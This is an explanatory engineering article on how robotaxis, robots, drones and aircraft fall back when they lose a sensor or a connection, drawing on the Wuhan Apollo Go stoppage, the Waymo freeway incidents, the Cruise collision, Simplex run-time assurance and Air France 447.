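On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the road in Wuhan and could not move. Wuhan is the service's largest fully driverless area in China. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu lists 100 or more stopped cars, some of them on elevated roads. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网), gives 80 to 100, on major roads including the city's second and third ring roads.

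Official findings on the cause are limited, and everything more specific comes from the press or passengers. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) summarises the police notice, which gave a system failure as the preliminary cause and reported no injuries. On 2 April the city's transport bureau said it had begun to investigate the root cause and would publish the result. By 5 September Baidu had not disclosed what went wrong or what it had corrected.

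| Explanation | Where it comes from | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| A system failure | Wuhan police | Official but preliminary |
| A network fault | A customer-service worker, as a passenger recalled the call | Second-hand |
| Lost contact with the cloud platform, which made the cars stop where they were | 凤凰网 | Press report, no published evidence |
| A safety self-check that some unexpected event set off | An unnamed industry source | Informed guess |

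These explanations are compatible, because a lost connection could be the unexpected event that triggered the self-check. The passenger who heard about a network fault had also seen a message on the car's screen about an abnormal driving system. That message could mean either that the car had only lost its connection or that its own driving software had stopped working.

The remedy depends on the cause. If only the link failed, the cars still had working cameras, brakes and driving software, and could probably have driven somewhere safer before stopping. In that case, the designers chose too crude a fallback. If the servers sent bad data or disabled the cars' software, moving aside might have been more dangerous than staying put, and the Cruise collision of 2023 showed that a car should not always try to leave its lane. Baidu would then need to isolate its cars from server faults, and a better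 stopping manoeuvre would not help much.

Whatever the cause, stopping in the lane endangered people. 凤凰网 reports several rear-end collisions in which drivers could not avoid the stationary cars, and says one passenger spent almost two hours on an elevated road until traffic police came. The emergency button and back-seat telephone brought no effective help. In a later 凤凰网 article, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a passenger describes pressing the emergency button repeatedly and being cut off each time, then calling customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. Baidu's support lines may have been overloaded, as Waymo's were, because all the passengers needed help at once.

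One passenger, stopped on an ordinary street, found that the doors opened normally and walked away. Working doors are little help on an elevated ring road, where a passenger who gets out is standing in fast traffic.

Baidu suspended Apollo Go throughout Wuhan the next day. China later halted new robotaxi permits, and San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reported on 23 July that authorisation was in force again after a suspension of several months. Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August, but only in outlying districts. Industry observers cited by FintecDaily said that operating there avoids the crowded centre and its main roads. This restriction reduces the harm another mass stop would cause, but not the chance of one happening.

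A draft mandatory national standard, completed on 16 June 2026, goes further. When communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, the driving system would have to carry out a reasonable control strategy with its own equipment, and could not depend on remote staff to get the car to safety. Whether this would rule out stopping in a ring-road lane depends on what counts as reasonable. The UN rules are similarly unclear about where a car may come to rest.

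### Closed freeway lanes and a police traffic break

Waymo's freeway problem developed over seven months. After its cars entered construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, the company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. It did so again after further entries in the San Francisco Bay Area in May. It began installing new software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June, according to its filing with NHTSA. The recall covered 3,871 cars.

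The software was meant to recognise construction zones better and give them more weight against other hazards. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote staff do more if a car entered one. The eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November still happened after these changes, though Waymo says none led to a collision or an injury, as Rivers reports. The June remedy may have kept cars out of many other closures, but it didn't solve the problem.

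In early November three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo car came upon a *traffic break* on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, highway patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody passes them while a crew clears debris or an accident further on (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo car tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder before an officer blocked it. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the two events to 5 and 6 November, but other accounts suggest they happened a few days later.

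During a traffic break, the lane markings are intact, the posted speed limit hasn't changed, and the road beyond the patrol car is often open. Those cues would normally support overtaking a slow vehicle, but the police have suspended the usual rule without putting up a sign. A list of planned closures doesn't help, because traffic breaks aren't planned far enough ahead to be on it.

Hogan was confused by his first traffic break, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. He could do this without knowing the rule, as long as he noticed that a police car with its lights on was behaving strangely and treated that as a reason not to pass. A robotaxi could have a similar fallback for unfamiliar behaviour by emergency vehicles. The fallback would sometimes hold the car back unnecessarily, but the car would lose little time on a freeway where all the traffic is already slowing down.

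The California DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving from 11 November. A spokesman told KQED that the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones were "an imminent hazard to public safety" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The order applies to Waymo's permits for passenger service and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then took its driverless cars off freeways everywhere. They had been using freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

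Waymo's cars had eleven closed-lane incidents in 40 days, after a recall for the same kind of behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with the company's description of the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". On 20 November, Waymo announced a second freeway recall, covering 4,488 cars with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. At the end of the month, it still had no final remedy other than keeping the cars off freeways.

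To get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no timetable. Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which lets it collect evidence while a person can correct the car.

### Why more caution would not have fixed all three

The cars made different errors depending on whether they detected the loss. In both cities, the fallback started and left cars stopped in traffic. On the freeways it never started, so the cars kept driving at speed.

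Within a year, Waymo had to correct both too much caution and too little in the same fleet. It reprogrammed its cars to hesitate less at dark signals during a known blackout and to slow down more readily near possible roadworks. A general change in caution would not have fixed both problems, because more caution would have worsened the San Francisco jam and less would have made the freeway incidents more likely. Waymo's two changes don't conflict, because each applies in a different situation, but the car has to detect which situation it is in.

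Asking for confirmation also took longer as the backlog grew. In the small outages of Waymo's early years, staff answered within a few seconds, so it made sense for a car to ask even when its confidence was fairly high. With a long queue, the same request could take many minutes and leave the car blocking a street. The car has no information about the queue, but if the operator sent it the expected wait, it could treat the intersection as a four-way stop and cross, or turn off and park, when the wait was too long.

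### Failures shared across a fleet

In San Francisco and Wuhan, a single event stopped many cars together. Averages for individual cars can hide this danger. In a hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, each car is stuck for one hour in every thousand. That average is the same whether the cars fail independently or all at once. If they fail independently, usually none are stuck, and two or more are stuck at the same time only about half a percent of the time. If they all fail together, the whole fleet blocks the streets for an hour about every six weeks.

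Human drivers also get stuck in blackouts, but they don't all wait for the same remote staff to respond. Robotaxis share software, maps, servers, remote staff and retrieval crews, and any of these can turn a local difficulty into a mass stop. The freeway incidents also have a shared cause, though in a milder form. Seven cars with the same software made a similar mistake on the same day in May, which seven human drivers probably would not all have done.

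A shared event can also disrupt recovery. The power cut that darkened San Francisco's traffic signals also hit Waymo's facilities. It raised emergency calls by about 40% and calls to the fire department by 58%, so blocked streets mattered more than usual and firefighters were harder to spare for moving robotaxis. A fallback that relies on remote staff, a hotline and a tow crew has to work even when all of them are busy.

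Fleet size therefore affects safety even if the cars themselves don't change. Doubling the number of cars doubles the requests that a blackout produces, so a company that doesn't add staff at the same rate is more likely to be overloaded. The SFMTA's proposal to scale emergency plans with the fleet follows this logic.

### What incident reports cannot show

Incident reports rarely include the occasions when a fallback worked, because nobody has a reason to file one when a car recognises a closed ramp and takes the next exit. The published documents don't include the number of closures Waymo's cars encountered, so the failure rate behind the eleven closed-lane incidents is unknown. It would be one in a hundred if there were 1,100 encounters, but one in ten thousand if there were 110,000.

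Waymo's count of 7,000 dark signals crossed is a rare count of successes, but it is hard to use. Waymo hasn't said how many of those crossings needed a confirmation or how long the cars waited. Dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, since some of the stops happened elsewhere and for other reasons.

Records of these failures are also incomplete. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative told the commission in January 2026 that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". In its later filing, the company said it knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars by hand. The city found at least four, and believes its own records are far from complete because staff were too busy to write things down. It also admits that it can't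 always separate delays the robotaxis caused from delays the power cut would have caused anyway.

Crash statistics leave out the delays that robotaxis cause when they block a street without hitting anything. Waymo puts its rate of serious crashes 95% below that of human drivers, and that figure could be accurate without reflecting the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late.

Waymo already has some of the missing data. It logs its stoppages and reports them to the California commission every quarter, but it claims those reports are confidential, so the city cannot see how long the stops lasted or where they happened. Waymo made a voluntary exception for the blackout and released the total. The SFMTA has asked the commission to reject confidentiality claims for stops on public roads, so that planners can check whether cars tend to get stuck near fire stations, hospitals or bus routes.

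## When is stopping the wrong response?

Most automated vehicles stop by default when they can no longer drive normally, for good reasons. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so halving the speed removes three-quarters of the energy it could bring to a collision, and stopping removes the rest. Stopping also needs little perception, and an engineer can specify it as a single braking rate and measure it on a test track. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) add in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* that a human driver who suddenly lost sight and control would probably brake too.

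*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) points out that stopping by default assumes that the surroundings can adapt to a stationary vehicle. A car that stops on a motorway can still be hit at speed by a lorry coming up behind it. Some machines, such as aircraft in flight, can't stop at all.

### Braking with traffic behind

Brettin and colleagues tested the simplest kind of stop in the simulated connection loss described in section 1. They used about 186,000 starting scenes based on recordings of real traffic. They modelled the following driver once with a standard traffic model and once as someone who brakes fully after a fixed reaction time. Any immediate, substantial braking to a standstill led to high collision rates.

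A driver who sees a red light or a child in the road can expect the car in front to brake, but can't see that the car has lost its connection. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, one second apart, and the following driver needs 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake at 8 metres per second squared, the second hits the first at about 38 km/h. If the first brakes at only 4 and the second at 8, they don't collide.

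The simulation was meant only to show that such collisions are plausible. Its collision rates are not a forecast, because the simulated cars move only forwards and cannot swerve. The result is still enough to establish that even the simplest stop requires the driver behind to have room to react.

Gentler braking is also risky, because the car travels further with nobody steering and is more likely to leave its lane or hit something ahead. Researchers at TU Munich have proposed a *free corridor*, in which the remote operator sees the path the car would follow if the connection dropped and has to keep that path clear. Brettin and colleagues object that an operator may be unable to keep a long corridor clear among parked cars or roadworks. A short corridor requires the car to brake almost fully, which brings back the danger of being hit from behind.

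### Comparing the harm over time

Let *M* be the expected harm from the stopping manoeuvre, *r* the expected harm per minute while the car is stationary where it stops, and *T* the number of minutes until it drives on or someone removes it. The expected harm of stopping is then *M* + *rT*. Continuing in a reduced form, such as driving slowly to the next exit, has an expected harm of *K*. Stopping is better when *M* + *rT* < *K*.

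In this example, a car on a motorway has lost one of its cameras. The numbers are invented, and one unit of risk is a one-in-a-million chance of a serious injury.

| Option | Manoeuvre or drive | Each minute afterwards | Total if recovery takes 2 minutes | Total if recovery takes 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | 10 | 5 | 20 | 610 |
| Stop on the shoulder | 40 | 0.5 | 41 | 100 |
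| Drive slowly to the next exit and park | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

The ranking reverses completely, although the car, the fault and the road are the same in both cases. Stopping in the lane is best if recovery takes less than about seven minutes, the shoulder is best if it takes between seven and 80 minutes, and the exit is best if it takes longer.

The car has to choose before anyone knows how long recovery will take. Because the harm grows in proportion to *T*, the average wait matters more than the most common one. If nine stops in ten last two minutes and the tenth lasts two hours, the average is 13.8 minutes. The expected harm is then about 47 for the shoulder and 79 for the lane, even though the lane would be the better choice in nine stops out of ten.

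A designer also can't treat *T* as fixed, because it grows when many cars need help at once, as in San Francisco and Wuhan.

The harm per minute includes harm to people who never come near the car. After a fatal shooting in Austin in 2026, a stationary robotaxi obstructed an ambulance crew until emergency workers steered it out of the way, according to Tandon and colleagues. An average value of *r* doesn't show that a stopped car on a city street may do almost no harm for an hour and then a great deal in one minute. Pulling over doesn't always avoid this. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several automated cars pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including near a ramp. Tandon and colleagues collected these incidents because something went wrong in them, so the list can't be used to estimate how often stops cause such harm.

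The first term, *M*, depends on what the car can still detect. If the missing camera covered the side nearest the shoulder, *M* for moving there might be 700 units instead of 40. Stopping in the lane would then be better than moving to the shoulder, even with a two-hour wait.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the boards of Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, and Cruise (2024) filed the report with the California Public Utilities Commission. The report included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the law firm's findings and Exponent's analysis into one timeline.

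| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | The software classifies the woman correctly as a pedestrian for the last time |
| 0 | The front of the car hits her at 30 km/h, and the system registers a side impact |
| 0.2 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with the woman underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and receive video and sound |
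| 5.8 | Wheel slip makes the car switch to a degraded mode, and it slows down |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about six metres |

Tandon and colleagues list the collision in a table of stopping incidents, but the car was right to stop at first and did further harm by moving again. The woman survived, but without the wheel slip the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

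According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the car's fallback was either to pull over or to stay put, depending on the other road users involved, the point of impact and the apparent severity. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent found the car chose wrongly because it was mistaken about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was.

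The collision also involved a lost cue. The car had tracked the woman on and off until just before the impact, when its own body blocked much of the lidar's view of her. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them as part of a person. The car then moved as though nobody was there. When a person disappears from the sensors moments after a vehicle has hit her a few metres away, it is much more likely that the system has failed to detect her than that the road is empty.

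Pulling over, like any fallback, has preconditions. After a collision, it is safe only if nobody is under the car or touching it, the car's estimate of its position is correct, and the way to the kerb is clear. The collision that triggers the fallback can make all of these conditions false. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so a check for broken components would not have prevented the manoeuvre.

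Koopman argues that after a collision a car should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be underneath it. He thinks a brief wait for remote staff is justified even if the car blocks the road. In this case the staff connected within five seconds, but the car had started to move one-twentieth of a second after stopping.

Koopman suggests that criticism of robotaxis that had become stranded in traffic may have encouraged Cruise to design cars that moved out of the way quickly. About ten robotaxis had stopped together in the city's North Beach neighbourhood that August. If he is right, trying to avoid blocking streets made the cars more likely to move when they should have stayed still.

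Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision could have happened every 10 million to 100 million miles (Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*). The fleet had driven a little over five million miles by then. The chance of at least one such collision over that distance is about 39% at a rate of one per 10 million miles, and about 5% at one per 100 million. The collision is therefore some evidence that the true rate was near one per 10 million miles, or higher.

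### Judging a stopped condition

An authority that approves a vehicle has to judge all of its stops together. Kröger and Brettin cite a proposal for doing this in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021). As they describe it, whether a stop is acceptable depends on how often the vehicle performs the manoeuvre, how risky its stopped position is and how quickly someone resolves the situation.

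The last two are close to *r* and *T* in the comparison above, which left out frequency. Frequency can outweigh both. Using the same invented figures, if every stop lasts ten minutes, a lane stop adds 60 units and a shoulder stop adds 45. Over a million kilometres, a car that stops in its lane once every 100,000 km accumulates 600 units, while a car that always reaches the shoulder but stops once every 1,000 km accumulates 45,000.

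Frequency is also the easiest of the three to misread. A car's count can be low because the car fails to detect that it should stop, as happened with Waymo's cars at closed lanes. An authority would also need to count missed fallbacks, which are much harder to find in a vehicle's records.

In the original paper, Gyllenhammar and colleagues treat the minimal risk condition as a way to keep an automated vehicle inside its operational design domain (ODD). They argue for a hierarchy of such conditions because vehicles can degrade in many different ways. According to Kröger and Brettin, the conditions are ranked by how restrictive they are. For a robotaxi, the least restrictive might be to finish the trip and take no more passengers. More restrictive options could be, in order, parking at the next suitable place, stopping on the shoulder and stopping in the lane. The car would use the least restrictive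 option that its remaining abilities support.

Smith's ranking in section 2 would help an authority judge where a car has stopped, while this hierarchy would help the car choose what to do. However, a fixed order can only approximate the best choice. In the motorway example, the order reversed when the length of the wait changed, so a car that follows a fixed list will sometimes drive a long way with a fault when it could have stopped for two minutes.

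BSI extends the comparison to the event that triggered the fallback. Its guide BSI Flex 1888 combines the trigger, the manoeuvre and the final condition into a *minimal risk event*, and sorts manoeuvres and conditions by risk. BSI's *Enabling safe adoption of automated vehicles through best practice* explains that including the trigger helps select the event with the lowest overall risk. Moving to the shoulder may be sensible when a camera breaks but dangerous on flash ice, even if the car would end up in the same place.

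### Continuing within tighter limits

A vehicle with a partial failure may not have to stop. It can instead keep driving within a *restricted operational design domain (ODD)*, the part of its original domain that its remaining abilities cover. Colwell and colleagues proposed this in 2018, and Brettin and colleagues repeat their example of a sensor failure that shortens the car's detection range.

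The new limit on speed follows from that distance. A car that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 90 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. If its detection range falls to 45 metres, it can still stop within that range from about 20 metres per second, or 74 km/h. That may be fast enough for a city or a country road. On a motorway the car would be much slower than the traffic around it, so its restricted ODD might let it drive only as far as the next exit.

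Koopman and two colleagues had a related idea. They divide the ODD into small parts, called *μ-ODDs*, and give each its own driving behaviour, such as slower and more careful driving on ice.

Restricted ODDs would also help under the EU's general rule, which could keep a car that has stopped with a broken sensor from driving on, because the car could tighten its limits while still moving instead of stopping. The manufacturer would have to define and test the restricted ODD beforehand.

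It is also better to decide early whether to stop. Kröger and Brettin note that a car on a motorway shoulder may be safer staying there even after its problem has cleared, because it would have to rejoin fast traffic from a standstill.

The approach works only for losses that the car can measure, so it doesn't help when a lane marking has changed its meaning.

### Remote driving only where the car can stop alone

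In *remote driving*, a person at a distance steers and brakes the vehicle in real time. Companies currently choose where to do this mainly by network quality. Brettin and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing locations this way cannot make remote driving safe, because the connection depends on mobile masts and network traffic that the manufacturer does not control.

Their alternative, introduced in section 1, is to allow remote control only where the car can stop adequately without the link. They call these conditions the *teleoperation ODD*. In their construction site example, the operator could guide the car through if the car had a system that could stop it adequately anywhere inside. Otherwise the car would have to perform its manoeuvre before entering, while still within the conditions its own driving system was designed for.

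The car's own driving system may be unable to make that stop, so Brettin and colleagues suggest a separate system used only to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. ISO 23793-1 instead treats the manoeuvre as a function of the automated driving system.

With such a backup, the manufacturer would no longer need to show that the connection almost never fails. But remote driving could then take a car through only some of the places its own software can't handle. The backup would also have to cope with some of the same difficult scenes, though only well enough to stop rather than drive through them.

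The proposal is a design concept that doesn't specify how to build the stopping system. An operator could also cross the limit without noticing, leaving the car with no defined response to a lost connection. Brettin and colleagues say that deliberately driving beyond the limit might be justified in an emergency, such as rescuing people in a natural disaster.

### The argument for keeping stops simple

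Engineers who prefer a simple stop can accept that it sometimes causes harm and still object to the alternatives, because each added option needs a rule for choosing it and someone has to verify that rule. With 20 kinds of fault, one manoeuvre gives 20 combinations to check and four give 80. If the car may switch from any of them to any other partway through, there are another 240. After the October 2023 collision, Cruise needed about three weeks of driving-data searches and simulations to establish whether and when one wrong choice could happen again.

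Giving a system more responses to choose from also makes it rely on perception when perception is least trustworthy. The Cruise car could have stayed still, but it misjudged the collision and moved, dragging a person. A rule to always stay still after hitting something would have prevented that.

The argument for stopping is strong for cars that have just been in a collision, where moving could be disastrous and a remote check may take only seconds. It is weaker for a car with a minor fault on a motorway, which can still perceive most of its surroundings and may face a long wait. The braking in a simple stop is easier to verify, but whether the stop is safe depends on the traffic behind and the time until recovery, which can't be measured on a test track. The UK Law Commission recognised that a remotely driven car that stops in its lane might be hit from behind, and left it to the developer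 to show that the system is safe enough.

A designer can answer much of the objection by making the car stay stopped unless it has positive evidence that moving is safe. After a collision, the car would have to confirm that nobody is underneath or close to it before moving. A pedestrian's disappearance from the sensors would count as a reason to wait.

That evidence should come from equipment that the original fault is unlikely to have affected. Kröger and Brettin draw on experience in the nuclear industry, where adding copies of the same component was not enough to make vital safety systems extremely reliable. Operators also needed different designs, such as different kinds of diesel generator for emergency power. Similarly, a car that has lost its cameras to glare or dirt could use radar to check for traffic on its way to the shoulder, because a second set of cameras might fail for the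 same reason as the first.

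## How do robots and aircraft switch to a simpler way of operating?

A simple controller is easier to verify than a capable one, but it usually performs worse. Engineers can install both and add a switch between them. Lui Sha described this design, the *Simplex architecture*, in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

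### A capable controller and a trusted one

A Simplex system has an *advanced controller*, which performs well but which nobody has proved safe, and a *trusted controller*, which is simple enough to verify. A *decision module* chooses between them in a repeating cycle:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. If the trusted controller could still keep the system safe from that state, the command goes ahead.
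4. Otherwise, the trusted controller takes over.
5. Once the system is stable again, control can return to the advanced controller.

Sha explains the principle with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange a list, but not add, delete or change any items, and a short verified program then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct and usually fast.

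Checking a control command is harder, because there may be no way to tell whether a particular steering command is correct. The decision module only has to establish that the trusted controller could handle the state the command would produce. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest. Some poor commands still get through, but they reduce performance without making the system unsafe.

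Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

The decision module can reject a bad command without identifying the cause. If a robot's camera freezes and its policy steers towards a wall, the module doesn't have to detect the frozen camera to reject the command. But it needs another way to measure the distance to the wall.

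### The latest moment to switch

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines two sets of states that the timing of the switch depends on. *Admissible* states satisfy every safety constraint. *Recoverable* states are the admissible states from which the trusted controller can guarantee that the system stays within the recoverable set. If a robot is moving at 3 metres per second towards a shelf half a metre away, its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but not recoverable if the robot can't stop within that distance.

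Suppose a warehouse robot is travelling straight towards a shelf. Let *d* be the distance to the shelf, *v* the robot's speed, *b* the deceleration its brakes can provide, and *τ* the delay before they take effect. The robot covers *vτ* during the delay and *v*²/(2*b*) while braking, so it can recover if

*d* ≥ *vτ* + *v*²/(2*b*).

This assumes a constant speed during the delay. If the advanced controller could still be accelerating at a rate *a*, the robot needs more room:

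*d* ≥ *vτ* + *aτ*²/2 + (*v* + *aτ*)²/(2*b*).

The table applies these formulas to a robot travelling at 3 metres per second that brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. Each row adds a complication to the row above.

| Assumption | Distance at which the robot must switch |
|---|---|
| The brakes act instantly | 3.0 m |
| The brakes act after 0.4 seconds | 4.2 m |
| The robot may accelerate at 1 m/s² during the delay | 5.1 m |
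| A wet floor halves the braking | 9.0 m |

The decision module also checks the robot's state only at intervals. If it checks ten times a second, the robot travels another 30 centimetres between checks. Designers commonly compensate by shrinking the recoverable set by a margin that depends on the interval's length and the fastest rate at which the state can change.

The recoverable set has preconditions, just as a policy does. If the designers assumed a dry floor and set the switch at 5.1 metres, a robot that accelerates during the delay on a wet floor will hit the shelf at about 2.4 metres per second. The trusted controller will work as designed but start too late to prevent the collision.

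For a complicated machine, working out the set in advance may be impractical. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup controller with checks while the system runs. The system accepts a new sequence of commands only after verifying it, and uses a stored safe sequence if the check takes too long. Because the safety proof depends on the checks and the stored sequence, the backup controller can be too complex to verify. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions among groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands.

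### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this approach *run-time assurance*. Its main standard is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the standards organisation ASTM. ASTM wrote it mainly for drones whose software, including machine learning, is hard to certify by traditional methods. ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed main controller.

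The standard describes a safety monitor, a switch and one or more *recovery functions*, which correspond to the trusted controller. It also adds an input manager, which checks data before the other components use it. The monitor must act at a threshold inside the actual safety limit. For the warehouse robot, the limit is contact with the shelf and the threshold is the switching distance. Designers must account for every delay from the sensor's input to the end of the recovery.

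They must also work out where the protection applies. If *D*ₘ is the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour, and *D*ᵣ the set in which at least one recovery function works, the system has coverage only in their intersection:

*D* = *D*ᵣ ∩ *D*ₘ.

This test is useful for a lost cue because the loss can remove a condition from either set. One drone may have a good emergency landing routine but no monitor that recognises a frozen position signal. Another may detect the frozen signal immediately but have only recovery functions that require a position. Neither drone has coverage for the frozen signal, and the standard requires designers to keep the system within its coverage.

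ASTM's worked example is a ground collision avoidance system. The US Air Force has fielded a version of it on its F-16s. The pilot flies the aircraft until it is about to hit the ground. An autopilot then takes over, performs a recovery manoeuvre, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the manoeuvre in the Air Force system as a predefined roll and pull.

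Here the pilot is the capable but unproven controller, because even a licensed pilot can become disoriented or lose consciousness. The standard also allows a person to be the recovery function. But a recovery function's output has to be available the moment the system selects it, which is hard for a person to manage after hours of watching an autopilot.

### What counts as a safe fallback for different machines

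An industrial robot arm is bolted to the floor, so it can usually stop safely. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three *stop categories*:

- Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings it to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 0 cuts power immediately, so it depends least on the control software, but the arm may leave its planned path as it stops, and a gripper that needs power may drop its load. Category 1 keeps the arm on its path but needs the motors and control to work until the arm stops. ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, uses the same categories. Its third and current edition is ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025).

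A flying drone can't cut its power safely. If it loses its control link, a common fallback is to climb to a preset height, return to the take-off point and land. This works well if the drone can still determine its position and has enough battery and a clear route. If it can't determine its position but still has its control link, the operator may be able to land it by hand. A drone that loses both, as can happen when someone jams its radio signals, can't find its way back or receive the operator's commands.

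A drone that loses its position fix may still be able to stay level and descend using its motion and pressure sensors, but it will drift with the wind. A descent from 60 metres at 1.5 metres per second takes 40 seconds, during which a wind of 5 metres per second could carry the drone up to 200 metres. This drift is probably acceptable over farmland, but it could be dangerous beside a motorway. The designer therefore needs separate fallbacks for a lost link, a lost position and the loss of both.

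Cutting the power to a walking robot makes it fall, so an emergency stop that does this can be dangerous. If a rigid robot with its mass concentrated 0.9 metres above its feet leaned by one degree and nothing corrected it, it would be leaning by about 14 degrees a second later. A robot whose joints go limp would collapse sooner. It is usually better for the robot to crouch or lie down under power and then switch off, like a slow category 1 stop. But this requires power, working joints and a sense of balance. If the robot loses any of them, it may still fall, and people nearby then need to be out of its reach.

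The engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stable when still. According to a proposal for a new ISO standard, published by the British manufacturing association MTA, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots does not apply in industry.

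The new standard is ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. Novanta, a company in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which implies completion around mid-2028. In June 2026, ISO's project page listed the text as a committee draft out for consultation. A parallel European project began in January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards institute.

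The draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it does not cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. A second part will cover integrating the robots into particular applications.

| Machine and loss | Possible fallback | What the fallback still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm, any serious fault | Stop and cut the power | Brakes that hold the arm |
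| Drone, control link | Return to the take-off point and land | Position, battery and a clear route |
| Drone, position | Stay level and descend | Motion and height sensors, and open ground |
| Walking robot, a camera | Crouch, then cut the power | Power, joint control and balance |
| Airliner, airspeed | Hold a known pitch and thrust | Pitch measurement and engine control |

### Air France 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 did not use the procedure in the last row of the table. On the night of 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was cruising at about 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris, with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. BEA, the French accident investigation authority, reconstructed what happened next from the flight recorders in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

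Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell sharply from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and then the automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
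|---|---|
| 11 seconds | One copilot calls out that they have lost the speeds |
| About 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The copilot flying the aircraft had pulled the nose up and climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. When the stall warning sounded, he increased thrust and kept pulling up. The aircraft stalled and stayed stalled until impact. All 228 people on board died.

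The crew should have used the fallback procedure for this loss, which is to switch off the automatic systems and set the pitch and thrust to values that keep the aircraft level. The procedure replaces the lost cue with pitch and thrust, which don't depend on the blocked probes. Neither copilot called for it, even though both knew they had lost the airspeed readings. No message on their screens clearly showed that the airspeed measurements disagreed, and neither copilot had practised the procedure or manual flying at high altitude.

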